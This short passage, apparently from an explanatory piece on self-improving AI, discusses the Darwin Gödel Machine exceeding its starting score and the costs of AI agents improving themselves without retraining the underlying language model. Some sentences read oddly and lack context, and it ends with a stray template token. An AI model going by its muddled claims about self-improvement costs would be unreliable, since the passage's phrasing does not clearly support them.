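The work needed was modest in every case. The Darwin Gödel Machine passed its starting score within two weeks, and the cost did not rise sharply as its agents matched the original. But no agent had to train the language model, which was by far the most expensive part. The cost of an AI training one alone is unknown, though companies have spent a finite amount on each new model so far.
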